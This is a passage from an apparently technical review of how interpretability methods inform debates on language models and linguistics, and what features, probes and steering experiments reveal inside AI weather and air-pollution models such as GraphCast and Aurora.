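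Roni Katzir and Danny Fox argue that language models miss two basic distinctions that linguists make. The first is between what speakers know about their language and what they manage to say or understand on a given occasion, when memory may fail them. The second is between whether a sentence is grammatical and how likely it is. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but improbable, and a system that only assigns probabilities has no obvious way to represent the difference.

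Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied to Piantadosi in 2023 that a scientific theory has to give explanations people can interpret, which accurate predictions alone don't provide. They added that judging whether a model matches human ability already requires a theory of that ability.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald defended a position between these in a 2025 article that drew about 25 commentaries. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) restates it in reply. They accept that linguistic theory contains the best available account of human grammar and don't want models to replace it, but they think models provide evidence about what a learner can acquire and how it might represent the result. In their view, many critics reason that models can represent only strings of words because they learn from strings of words. By the same reasoning, children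 could represent only sounds. The commentators Rawski and Heinz call this centrism an illusion and suspect that it would leave linguistics with little to do.

### Languages that no child could learn

Researchers can test Chomsky's claim about impossible languages by building such languages and training models on them. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered an English corpus in several ways and trained GPT-2 small, an old language model, from scratch on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, at random or by a fixed rule. In others they reversed all or part of each sentence.

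A third group changed how verbs mark number. In the control version, a separate marker for singular or plural came right after the verb. In the impossible versions, it came either four words or four word fragments later. Linguists often hold that no human grammar has a rule that depends on counting words.

To measure learning, the researchers used perplexity on new sentences:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p),

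where p is the same probability as in the training loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely fragments. Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each language. The control version of English had the lowest perplexity in every group. Random shuffles were the hardest and small local shuffles were much easier, while reversal and counting made only a small difference. The models did learn the counting rules, but less well than the natural rule.

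Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference to information locality, the tendency in human languages for words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling separates these words. A model trained to predict the next fragment benefits from their closeness, and perhaps a listener who has to understand speech as it arrives does too.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They argue that any learner will do badly on random word order because there is nothing to learn. A different fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages instead of one, and is harder for that reason alone. They consider simple languages that break the rules of human grammar more informative, such as English with part of each sentence reversed, and the model learned these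 almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every altered version was still harder than English, and that a model can be informative even if it can learn more than human languages.

Critics have also questioned the choice of languages. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the comparison omits languages whose rules depend on constituents, the phrases that act as units within a sentence. The objection is a good one for the test of verb markers, because neither "put the marker right after the verb" nor "put it four words after the verb" involves phrases. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, call the ranking of the impossible languages arbitrary, because no measure of how many rules each one breaks supports it.

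Two larger studies then gave conflicting answers. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on matching texts in 12 languages and on shuffled or reversed versions of each. The real language had the lower average perplexity throughout training in every case but one. The exception was Italian with neighbouring fragments swapped, which had a slightly lower perplexity than real Italian, but the difference was not significant. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892).

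Part of the conflict comes from the choice of alterations. Ziv and colleagues included one that only swaps the first and third fragments of a sentence, which leaves most of the language intact. Their test also gives tiny and large differences the same weight. When they swapped neighbouring fragments throughout the sentence, the real language was easier in eight of nine cases, which agrees well with Yang and colleagues' results.

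The disagreement over full reversal is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues found reversed text harder for models than the original in all 12 languages, but Ziv and colleagues found this in only two of nine. The two teams divided text into fragments differently and used different training settings and amounts of data. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices might change the results, but argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on them.

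Both teams found that perplexity did not separate real languages from impossible ones when they pooled all the languages. In Yang and colleagues' results, for example, ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

The strong claim that models learn all languages equally easily is therefore false, at least for GPT-2 and thoroughly shuffled text. But the evidence that models have a specifically human-like preference is weak. Yang and colleagues also got a mixed result on a subtler test, which compared orders of noun, adjective, number and determiner that occur in known languages with orders that occur in none. Perplexity did not distinguish the two groups, but a test of how well the models generalised did.

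In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose using such failures to improve the models. Most language models have almost perfect memory for the text in front of them. Weakening that memory might strengthen their preference for nearby words. If the model then separated possible from impossible languages better, this would support the hypothesis that limits on human memory shape grammar. The model's value as a research tool would depend on how well researchers could justify the link to human minds.

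### How much text does a learner need?

Yang and colleagues use 10 million words as an estimate of what a child hears in the first two to five years. Large language models are trained on vastly more. Bowers and Mitchell therefore argue that the models behave as one would expect of learners without innate help, because they eventually learn the language, but only from more words than any child could hear.

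This is a serious objection to Piantadosi's existence proof, because the question was whether grammar can be learned from limited data. Katzir and two colleagues, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla, tested models trained on smaller corpora and found that they did poorly on some rare constructions unless the researchers added examples to the training data. One was the parasitic gap, as in "Which report did you file without reading?", where "which report" is the object of both "file" and "reading".

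Other experiments show that what a model learns depends on its training task as well as the amount of data. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, rather than the first. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to form questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training task, and their models learned the rule based on structure. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that learners need biases, but that these can be soft preferences, some of them useful well beyond language.

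Interpretability can show whether a model trained on a child-sized amount of text contains the same structures as a large one, though not how many words a child needs. For example, researchers could repeat the filler-gap interventions on models trained on 10 million words. If the directions still transferred between constructions, learning a shared mechanism would not require an enormous corpus. If they didn't, the models might be using a separate mechanism for each construction, even if they scored well on individual constructions.

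### Does similar behaviour imply a similar mechanism?

Philip Resnik, another commentator, imagines aliens who learn to write human language by reading everything people have ever written. He sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. Similarly, sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks find it by detecting electric fields and dolphins by using echoes.

Futrell and Mahowald accept the example but draw a different conclusion from it. They reply that dolphin scientists given a supply of sharks would learn a great deal about catching prey, including which parts of the dolphin's method are necessary. They also expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because networks trained to recognise images have developed representations similar to those in the visual system. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a similar resemblance for grammar, since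 vision may be a poor guide to it.

Interpretability can contribute most here. Kallini and colleagues looked inside their GPT-2 models to see how the models applied the rules for verb markers. They took a sentence with a singular subject, replaced one vector with the corresponding vector from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether the model now gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one. In roughly the first three layers, replacing the vector at the subject had this effect. In later layers, replacing the vector at the last position before the marker did. The pattern was the same whether the marker came straight after the verb, as in the natural rule, or four words later, so GPT-2 apparently applies a possible rule and an impossible one in the same way. The pattern did form earlier in training for the natural rule.

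According to Futrell and Mahowald, adults in a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. Ziv and colleagues note, however, that some researchers read brain imaging from this and later studies as evidence that people process possible and impossible languages in different brain regions. If that is right, humans and GPT-2 can both learn unnatural rules, but only humans process them differently from natural ones. The comparison is rough, because a brain region and a transformer layer are not equivalent units, but it shows how a model and a person could behave alike for different reasons.

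Asking a model about grammar is an even less reliable way to learn how it works. Murphy and colleagues invented the word "glart", which could mean an alien creature or "to please", and asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Even Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure of the answer. They also suspect that a model may use quite different machinery to discuss grammar than to produce ordinary sentences. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used different machinery to add two numbers than to explain how it had added them.

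### What would count as an explanation of grammar?

The deepest disagreement is about what linguists want from a theory. Kodner, Payne and Heinz argue that a network that predicts sentences explains nothing without a statement of the rules. A related objection is that language models are only models of the text they were trained on. *Modelling Language* (2024) rejects this because the models generalise from their training text, whereas a compressed image is only meant to preserve the original. That answers the objection that the models merely copy, but it still doesn't provide a statement of the rules.

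Futrell and Mahowald defend linguistic theory with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People successfully predict what others will do by attributing beliefs to them, although nothing in the brain may correspond neatly to each belief. Dennett calls such useful regularities "real patterns". Grammatical rules could be real in the same way, accurately describing a system whose underlying machinery is messy. On this view, failing to find a tidy rule inside a network does not show that the rule is false of the network or of people.

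The idea is attractive, but if a clean mechanism supports a linguistic theory and a messy one does not count against it, the theory is hard to refute with interpretability. To avoid this, linguists would have to say in advance how messy a mechanism can be and still count as a rule. Boguraev and colleagues raise the same question when they ask how systematic a behaviour must be to count as following a rule.

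Even finding a clear mechanism for grammar in a language model might not settle which linguistic theory deserves the credit. McCoy suggests that language models may have learned the formal structures that generative linguists in Chomsky's tradition propose. If so, Futrell and Mahowald say they would consider it a striking victory for that tradition. For now, they give more credit to the rival view that people learn grammar from patterns of use, because language models grew out of that view.

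The filler-gap experiment partly supports both views. To a considerable extent, the model uses one mechanism for questions, relative clauses and clefts, as a generative linguist would expect. The mechanism's strength also depends on how common a construction is and whether the filler is a person or a thing, as a linguist who stresses usage would expect. Psychologists could test for this second pattern in people, because hearing one construction makes another with the same structure easier to process, by an amount they can measure. If questions with "who" help people more with relative clauses about persons than with those about things, linguists will have learned from the model about something their standard account of gaps leaves out.

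## Which physical phenomena are represented inside weather models?

Meteorologists have decades of maps showing where cyclones, sea ice and rain belts were at a given hour. Researchers have compared such maps with the activations of GraphCast and Aurora and found many familiar phenomena represented there. It is harder to tell which of these the models learned in training and which were already obvious in the input.

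### Daily cycles, deserts and rain belts

MacMillan and Ouellette carried out the most detailed search. Their main sparse autoencoder learned 4,096 features from GraphCast's eighth layer without reference to weather phenomena, so they began by sorting the features by timing. They averaged each feature's activity over the globe and measured how strongly this average varied at different periods. The variation had clear peaks at periods of a year, half a year, a day and half a day.

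The shorter period in each pair comes from averaging over the globe. One feature is active over rainforests in daylight, first in one part of the world and then in another, so its global average rises more than once a day. Similarly, a feature that responds to winter winds near the poles would peak in the northern winter and again six months later in the southern one.

Maps of individual features were more informative. One feature is active in arid regions early in the morning, perhaps because the ground there is starting to warm, and another is active over the oceans at the same time of day. The map of a third resembles the intertropical convergence zone, the belt of heavy rain near the equator where the trade winds meet. A fourth corresponds to hot desert surfaces and moves with the seasons.

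The copy of GraphCast with random weights had daily and seasonal features too, so MacMillan and Ouellette also compared, by eye, maps of the 20 most active features from each model. Those from the random copy were mostly active over particular regions of the globe, whereas those from the trained model looked much more like weather. Since a random network still passes on much of its input, a sharper test would compare how well the best feature in each model detects something specific, such as a cyclone.

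*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* describes a simpler search, on a smaller version of GraphCast. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers fitted the main direction to mesh nodes around the Sahel, where moist air from the Gulf of Guinea gives way to dry Saharan air. When they mapped that direction over the whole globe, the map resembled humidity near the ground as far away as Australia and the eastern Pacific, though the resemblance weakened at around 50 degrees latitude.

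When they repeated this around a low-pressure trough over North America, the main direction produced a negative patch to the west and a positive patch to the east. Similar pairs appeared at other troughs in the northern mid-latitudes. These are preliminary case studies of the last layer. GraphCast's decoder has to produce humidity and pressure patterns from that layer, so finding them there is unsurprising.

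### Sea ice that GraphCast never receives

Two of the seasonal features are more surprising because they track sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as input nor predicts. One follows the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year and the other follows Antarctic sea ice, as recorded in satellite-era data from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. Sea ice affects the weather, partly by insulating the air from the warmer water below, so estimating where it lies would help with forecasting. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from the quantities it does receive.

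The feature may instead represent very cold air over a polar ocean. GraphCast's input includes air temperature, incoming sunlight and a map of land and sea, and a feature for such air would grow and shrink with the ice every year. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the same date in different years, looking for places where the ice edge had moved but the air temperature was much the same. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

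### How good is the cyclone feature?

On a sample from 2019 to 2021, the cyclone probes had F1 scores of 0.48 for the best feature and 0.01 for the best single entry of the activation vector. MacMillan and Ouellette describe the score of 0.01 as essentially random, which makes sense only if the sample kept its natural ratio of about 10,000 other nodes to each cyclone node. They gave the two groups equal total weight when training the probes. If they had also computed the scores on a balanced sample, 0.48 would be a poor result, because random guessing would get about 0.5.

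An F1 of 0.48 is fairly good at that ratio. GraphCast's mesh has 40,962 nodes, and about four of them lie inside a cyclone at a typical moment. If precision and recall are both 0.48, the feature detects about two of the four and produces about two false alarms among the remaining 41,000. A probe that labeled every node as a cyclone would have an F1 of 0.0002. A probe could reach the score of 0.01 by detecting every cyclone node and producing 200 false alarms for each one.

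Some of the cyclone feature's false alarms may not be mistakes. MacMillan and Ouellette counted a node as outside a cyclone if it lay only partly inside the area that people had marked, so activity at the edge of a real storm would count as a false alarm. On maps, the feature is active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones occur, and it followed Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019 along their tracks.

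The best cyclone features came from dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 entries rather than larger ones. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that a larger dictionary splits cyclones into several features, such as one for Atlantic hurricanes and another for Pacific typhoons, so no single feature finds them all.

The learned features had a much smaller advantage over single entries for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain to a coast. The best single entry scored 0.30, close to the scores of the learned features. This is probably because atmospheric rivers are closely related to the amount of water vapour in the air, which is already in the input.

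The search found no feature that scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure holds up the usual eastward movement of weather. Meteorologists define blocking partly by how long it lasts, and GraphCast receives only two states six hours apart, so it may have no good way to tell a block from an ordinary area of high pressure. The model might also represent blocking in a way the autoencoder missed. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) used an autoencoder with a more flexible response curve for each feature on SONNY, a much smaller weather model. One feature peaked over western Europe on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave, and overlapped the blocking high that caused the heatwave. The closest feature from an ordinary autoencoder lay over the Middle East.

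### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

To test whether the cyclone feature affects the forecast, MacMillan and Ouellette started GraphCast from the weather at noon (UTC) on 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly over the Gulf of Mexico. They ran the model for 40 steps, or ten days, and at every step multiplied the feature's strength by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

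Positive values of γ produced a stronger hurricane, with faster winds and lower central pressure, and negative values produced a weaker one. The effect grew steadily with γ. The storm kept roughly to its usual path and died out over land in every run except the one at γ = 0.5, where it grew out of control. One likely reason is that each forecast becomes the input for the next, so a stronger storm makes the feature more active, and the intervention then amplifies it again.

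MacMillan and Ouellette also asked whether the altered storms were physically possible. In most of the atmosphere, the upward push of pressure balances the weight of the air, a condition called hydrostatic balance:

∂p/∂z = −ρg,

where p is pressure, z height, ρ the density of air and g the acceleration due to gravity. Around a cyclone, the winds should also roughly satisfy gradient-wind balance,

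g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv,

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the wind circling it, and f a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward push of the pressure. The right side is the outward push that the circling air experiences.

This condition is demanding because wind and pressure can't change independently. If the wind is 40 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye of a storm at Ida's latitude, the pressure surface must rise outwards by about 3.5 metres per kilometre. If the wind is 10% stronger, the slope must be about 20% steeper. An intervention that scaled up every quantity in the storm by the same percentage would therefore break the balance.

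In the altered forecasts, wind speeds calculated from the pressure field closely matched the forecast winds at intermediate values of γ. Hydrostatic balance and conservation of mass also roughly held, except at the largest value of γ. The ERA5 data are not in perfect hydrostatic balance, so a small error was to be expected.

The feature may represent a whole cyclone, with its winds and pressure together. MacMillan and Ouellette offer another interpretation, that the model's later layers correct the change. The eight layers after the intervention were trained on weather in which wind and pressure are nearly always in balance, so they might turn even a rather unnatural change into a plausible storm. Pushing the vectors equally far in a random direction and checking the same balances would help test this. If the balances still held, they would be a property of the later layers and would reveal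 little about the feature.

### Convection and rotation

MacMillan and Ouellette had worried that the feature might merely detect strong rotation. The Ida experiment can't rule this out, as later work with the same autoencoder suggests. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, labelled features by the average conditions in which they were active. They picked one associated with convection, the strong upward motion in thunderstorms, and another associated with rotation of the air at low altitude. They then studied seven rapidly intensifying cyclones, including Ida, and changed the strength f of a feature near each storm to

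f′ = f + (α − 1) max(f − f₀, 0),

where f₀ is its usual strength at that place and time of year when there is no storm. If f = 5 and f₀ = 1, setting α = 0 brings the feature back to 1, and α = 2 raises it to 9.

Bringing the convection feature back to normal reduced the fall in the storm's central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same for the rotation feature reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. Control features that were active about as often worldwide had an effect of less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, these control features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so the intervention, which removes activity above the normal level, had very little to remove. Random directions of equal size are a fairer control, but Gu and Last used them only for a group of three convection features.

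Amplifying either feature made the storms stronger, which is useful because GraphCast usually makes such storms too weak. When Gu and Last chose the best α for each storm in hindsight, amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. The result was sensitive to α. For Typhoon Haishen, α = 1.5 halved the error, but α = 3 more than tripled it. When they instead chose α for each storm using the other six, the median error with the convection feature was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unaltered forecast.

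The rotation feature had a much lower median error in this test, 2.5 hPa. That is close to the 2.3 hPa from a standard statistical correction, which adds the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure. All these errors are measured against ERA5, GraphCast's training data, so the experiment shows that the features can move GraphCast's forecasts closer to that data. The storms' central pressures in ERA5 are still more than 40 hPa higher than the real ones.

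Doubling groups of convection or rotation features also made MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature up to 65% more active during Ida. The intervention strengthened the forecast storm, which then became the input for later steps. A cyclone feature would respond to a stronger storm however the model had produced it, so the increase doesn't establish a causal chain inside the model from rotation to cyclone.

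### A feature that belongs to the mesh

Some features follow GraphCast's mesh rather than the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette called these features spurious, but the model might still depend on them. Gu and Last looked for the clearest examples by shifting the input weather by 45 to 270 degrees of longitude. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, while a mesh feature should stay at the same nodes. Six features stayed at the same nodes under every shift.

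Removing one mesh feature increased the global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 19% two days into the forecast, averaged over six starting dates in 2020. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but followed the outline of the land made almost no difference. Many other mesh features, especially those covering smaller areas, also had less effect. Deleting every feature without a meteorological name might therefore damage the forecast badly.

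Gu and Last suggest that mesh features could help information travel between regions, since some nodes have long-range connections and others don't. In a first test, removing one of the features had a negligible effect on the changes that an amplified rotation feature caused elsewhere. Removing a mesh feature may instead cause damage because a feature that is active at the same nodes in all weather is close to a constant, and the later layers were trained with that constant in place. Replacing the feature with its average value at each node, rather than with zero, would show whether its variations carry any information.

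### Does another autoencoder find the same features?

Everything known about the cyclone feature so far comes from a single autoencoder. Training starts from random numbers, and in language models two autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features. Liu, Li and colleagues trained five autoencoders for each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 (*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, 2026). They took their labels from official storm records, which give each cyclone's centre and the extent of its gale-force winds.

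In one of the eighth-layer autoencoders, the best feature had a median F1 of 0.51 for the cyclone's location, so the earlier result was not an artifact of the crowdsourced labels. This feature was weak and patchy when Hurricane Dorian first formed in August 2019. It reached an F1 of 0.85 on 1 September, when the hurricane was well organised, and faded before the storm dissipated. It seems to respond to mature cyclones more than to cyclones in general.

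Liu and colleagues then asked how many features carry information about a cyclone's location, its intensity and the pattern of pressure around it. They scored every feature on each property and calculated an effective number of features,

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. Four features with equal shares give N = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, N is only about 1.9. The effective number was 18.5 for location, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The overlap between location and pressure pattern was concentrated in about four features.

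The figure for intensity doesn't show that GraphCast spreads intensity over hundreds of features. Liu and colleagues gave a feature credit if its strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, was closer to the storm's intensity than zero would be. A feature that usually responded at a middling level would earn credit even if it didn't follow changes in the storm's intensity.

The five autoencoders for the eighth layer had different leading features. The best feature's median F1 for location ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. In one autoencoder, the best feature for location was not the best for the pressure pattern, so a researcher who trained only that autoencoder might never have identified one feature as the cyclone feature.

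Liu and colleagues argue that the overall organisation is stable even though the individual features are not. In every autoencoder, several features carried information about location, and some of them also matched the pressure pattern. This recurred in all 16 layers. In the deeper layers, the leading feature matched the storm six hours later more closely than the current storm. But the comparison between autoencoders used only the four best location features from each, so the effective number could only range from 1 to 4. For the pressure pattern it varied from 1.2 to 2.9, more than half the possible range, so the stability is only rough.

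Liu and colleagues also say that their analysis cannot show how much of the organisation comes from real cyclones, from how GraphCast represents storms, or from the autoencoder. A real cyclone's location and pressure pattern go together, so a feature that matches one will tend to match the other, regardless of what GraphCast does with them.

In *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast*, Mathai, Higgins and colleagues (2026) found features that follow an atmospheric river's intensity and persist through GraphCast's layers. This goes beyond MacMillan and Ouellette's probes, which only tested whether an atmospheric river was present.

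### Land, heat and storms in Aurora

Research on Aurora has mostly used simpler methods. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear probes on the vectors that the encoder passes to the rest of the model. The probe for land and sea was right 99.9% of the time. Aurora's input already includes a map of land and sea, so this result shows only that the encoder preserves that information.

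When Richards and Balan raised the threshold for extreme heat from the warmest 25% of temperatures to the warmest 1%, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 99.0%, but recall fell from 95% to 80%, so the probe for the most extreme heat missed a fifth of the cases. This could be a weakness of the encoder, or the probe may have had too few examples.

Their third property was atmospheric instability, the tendency of air to rise and form thunderstorms. They measured it with the K-index,

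K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + D₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − D₇₀₀),

where T is the temperature and D the dew point at the pressure level shown, in hPa. The index is high when the air cools quickly with height and is moist lower down. For K above 35, a sign of likely thunderstorms, the probe had a precision of 94% and a recall of 92%. But the index is little more than a sum of temperatures and moisture levels that Aurora receives as input. The data also covered less than three days in July 2024, and there was no comparison with an untrained encoder. These results are consistent with an encoder that learned some meteorology and with one that merely passes its input along.

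Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, applied PCA to vectors from deeper inside a small version of Aurora, summarised over the United States for each day of 2005. The main direction accounted for 24% of the variation and separated winter from summer, but spring and autumn overlapped. Stormy days didn't separate from calm ones along the main directions or along the line between the two groups' averages.

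Aurora may still represent storms. Kasteleyn and Lucic had only 17 stormy days, chosen by wind speed alone, and they averaged over an area much larger than any one storm, so a feature active at a few positions would barely change the average. The seasonal direction is also weak evidence of learning, because Aurora's input includes the time and the weather itself changes with the seasons. A copy of Aurora with random weights might well have a similar direction.

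Kasteleyn and Lucic also studied the Great Storm of 1987, which struck north-western Europe. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces activity inside a model back through the layers and divides it among the inputs that contributed to it. The most relevant inputs lay around the storm's centre and its fronts, at several altitudes. Masking the most relevant 1% of grid points changed the forecast of pressure over Europe 3.3 times as much as masking a random 1%.

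This suggests that the method found inputs that mattered. But the random points came from the whole North Atlantic sector, more than half of which lies outside the region where the effect was measured. Part of the difference may only show that nearby weather matters more than distant weather. A better comparison would use random points at the same distance from the storm as the inputs the method found.

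### Weather patterns inside a pollution model

Microsoft has also produced a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution, by training the weather model further on data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS). This version predicts ozone, two oxides of nitrogen and other pollutants in 12-hour steps, without using any chemical equations. On most measures its forecasts are at least as accurate as those of CAMS. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether it had learned any chemistry.

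They began with a reaction that removes ozone:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂.

Sunlight breaks up NO₂, which leads to new ozone. Adding nitrogen oxides usually reduces ozone at first, but it can increase ozone where the air contains plenty of certain carbon compounds, such as those that tropical forests give off.

Hu and colleagues added 5 parts per billion (ppb) of both nitrogen oxides everywhere in the model's input. Twelve hours later, ozone was lower than in the unaltered forecast at 89% of surface grid points, and the median was 6.1 ppb lower, as the reaction would suggest. But in some places ozone fell below zero, which is impossible. After three days, the median was 0.5 ppb higher than in the unaltered forecast. A smaller addition of 0.5 ppb raised ozone over parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. Forests could explain this, but the model has no data on the carbon compounds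 involved, so it may have learned only that ozone behaves differently in these places.

In a more local test, Hu and colleagues added 100 ppb of nitrogen oxides to a single column of air over Beijing. Within 12 hours, predicted NO₂ had changed across East Asia and India, although in reality such a disturbance should stay near its source.

Aurora also failed to track wildfire smoke. In July 2022, fires in north-western Spain produced a plume of carbon monoxide that was in the model's starting data. The plume drifted north for two days in the CAMS forecast, but it had largely blurred into the background after one day in Aurora's. Chemistry only partly explains this, because Aurora receives no information about new emissions during a forecast. A model that learned to average over possible futures would also tend to blur a narrow plume.

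Hu and colleagues found mostly weather and geography inside the model. They applied PCA to the vectors before and after the main processing stage, and the first three directions accounted for 45 to 60% of the variation. Maps of these directions showed mountain ranges such as the Andes and large-scale patterns of air circulation. After processing, one map had a sharp boundary between day and night, and another had patterns that might reflect human activity. Either could be related to chemistry, but both have other possible explanations. Sunlight drives many chemical reactions, but day and night also affect the weather. The patterns that might reflect human activity could come from the fixed maps of typical emissions in the model's input.

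Hu and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 48 processing layers. Some features resembled plumes over the oceans, some followed day and night, and one was active almost entirely along a single line of latitude, a pattern with no physical meaning. They chose ten features that accounted for the largest share of a vector at some position and removed them one at a time. The removal with the largest effect changed surface ozone by 0.84 ppb on average and by up to 24 ppb in one place.

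These features affect the pollution forecast, but none of them controls only one pollutant or chemical process. Hu and colleagues examined two of them closely. Removing either one changed ozone, NO₂ and the other pollutants together, in patterns that often followed coastlines or winds. The researchers had selected unusually large components, so removing one might have disturbed almost any output.

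PCA finds only the largest variations, so chemical information could still be present in smaller ones. Hu and colleagues also point out that the last stage of the additional training made only limited changes to the weights, which may have left the weather model's representations largely intact. They propose checking whether a linear probe can recover the rates at which chemical reactions produce and destroy each pollutant. The model never receives these rates, so a successful probe would be much better evidence of learned chemistry than one that recovers a quantity already in the input.

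## In what order does a weather model build its forecast?

A physics-based model builds a forecast in the order the weather happens. ECMWF's model covers six hours in 48 steps, so after 24 steps it has a forecast map for three hours ahead. GraphCast covers the same six hours in 16 layers, but its training does not require the vectors after layer 8 to correspond to a weather map. In October 2026 Beylich and colleagues, a group in Munich, published maps they had obtained from such vectors in GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, using a version of the tuned lens they call intermediate decoding.

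### Getting a map out of a middle layer

When the researchers sent vectors straight from a middle layer to the decoder, the maps contained impossibly large values, as well as patterns that followed the model's own mesh or the blocks in which a transformer processes the globe. The decoder is suited to the totals and directions of the last layer, and the directions change with depth. When Beylich and colleagues mapped a single entry of the vectors layer by layer, its pattern sometimes changed abruptly from one layer to the next.

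The translators realign the vectors for the decoder. To fit them, the researchers ran each model on the weather of 2020, saved its vectors, and adjusted each translator to minimize the squared error between its output and the vectors after the last layer. After translation, the abrupt changes disappeared and the maps of single entries gained detail gradually.

The researchers also compared which entries tended to vary together at different layers. Translation made these patterns much more alike, though less so in ArchesWeather. The researchers warn that a few strongly varying directions can dominate this comparison, so it could miss a weak feature that matters physically.

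The 48 test forecasts also came from 2020, so the researchers had probably fitted the translators to most of them. This is unlikely to have inflated the results much, because each GraphCast translator has far fewer adjustable numbers than the roughly 48 million vectors they fitted it to.

### A first guess before the first layer

Beylich and colleagues scored each decoded forecast against ERA5 with

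relative error = MSE(decoded forecast) / MSE(no-change forecast),

where MSE is the mean squared error and the no-change forecast assumes that the weather stays as it is. A value of 1 means that the decoded forecast is no better than that assumption.

The largest single improvement came before the first processor layer. With all 16 layers skipped, GraphCast's error for most variables was about 30 to 70% of the error of a forecast that assumes no change. The range was 50 to 85% for Aurora and 60 to 80% for ArchesWeather, which forecasts 24 hours ahead, when a no-change forecast is less accurate.

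This is surprising because mesh nodes exchange information only in the processor. The 500 hPa geopotential measures the height of that pressure surface. The change in it that the encoder and decoder predicted had a correlation with the full forecast's change of 0.82 in GraphCast and 0.61 in each of the other two models. The maps showed the large waves of the middle latitudes moving downstream. Beylich and colleagues point out that each model receives two successive states and information about location and time, and that its encoder and decoder combine neighbouring grid points. That may be enough to predict how a large, regular wave will move.

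For temperature near the ground, the correlation was 0.94 in GraphCast but about 0.45 in the other two. GraphCast's input includes incoming sunlight, which probably explains the difference, since air near the ground warms and cools with the sun.

"Encoder and decoder alone" is a slight simplification, because a translator sits between them. A translator can only multiply and add, but a crude forecast needs little more. If the pressure surface was at height Z₀ six hours ago and is at Z₁ now, continuing the trend gives

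Z₁ + (Z₁ − Z₀),

which is a weighted sum. Some of the first guess may therefore be the translator's work.

After that, the forecast improved with every layer except Aurora's sixth, which made it slightly worse in all 48 cases. The improvement was roughly steady in GraphCast and Aurora, whereas the last four layers of ArchesWeather contributed an unusually large share. In all three models, forecasts of pressure and geopotential were good early, and forecasts of humidity improved most towards the end.

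In Aurora and ArchesWeather, each change of grid begins a new stage. The forecasts improved fastest at the start of a stage and more slowly towards the end. Beylich and colleagues take this as support for iterative refinement, the view that a network sets up a representation at the start of a stage and the following layers refine it. On a rival view, a network resembles many short computations that jointly contribute to the result, and a large change can come at any layer.

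### Large scales first

Beylich and colleagues measured what a single layer contributes by subtracting the map decoded before it from the map decoded after it. In an example over Europe and the North Atlantic, GraphCast's first layers changed the height of the 500 hPa surface by up to about 30 metres, in broad, smooth patches. Late layers changed it by at most about 4 metres, in much finer patterns. The largest changes in the wind near the ground shrank from 4.7 metres per second in the first layers to 1.3 in the late ones.

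The researchers then measured the typical scale of these changes worldwide. They split each map of changes into waves, numbered by ℓ, where a larger ℓ means a shorter wave, and calculated

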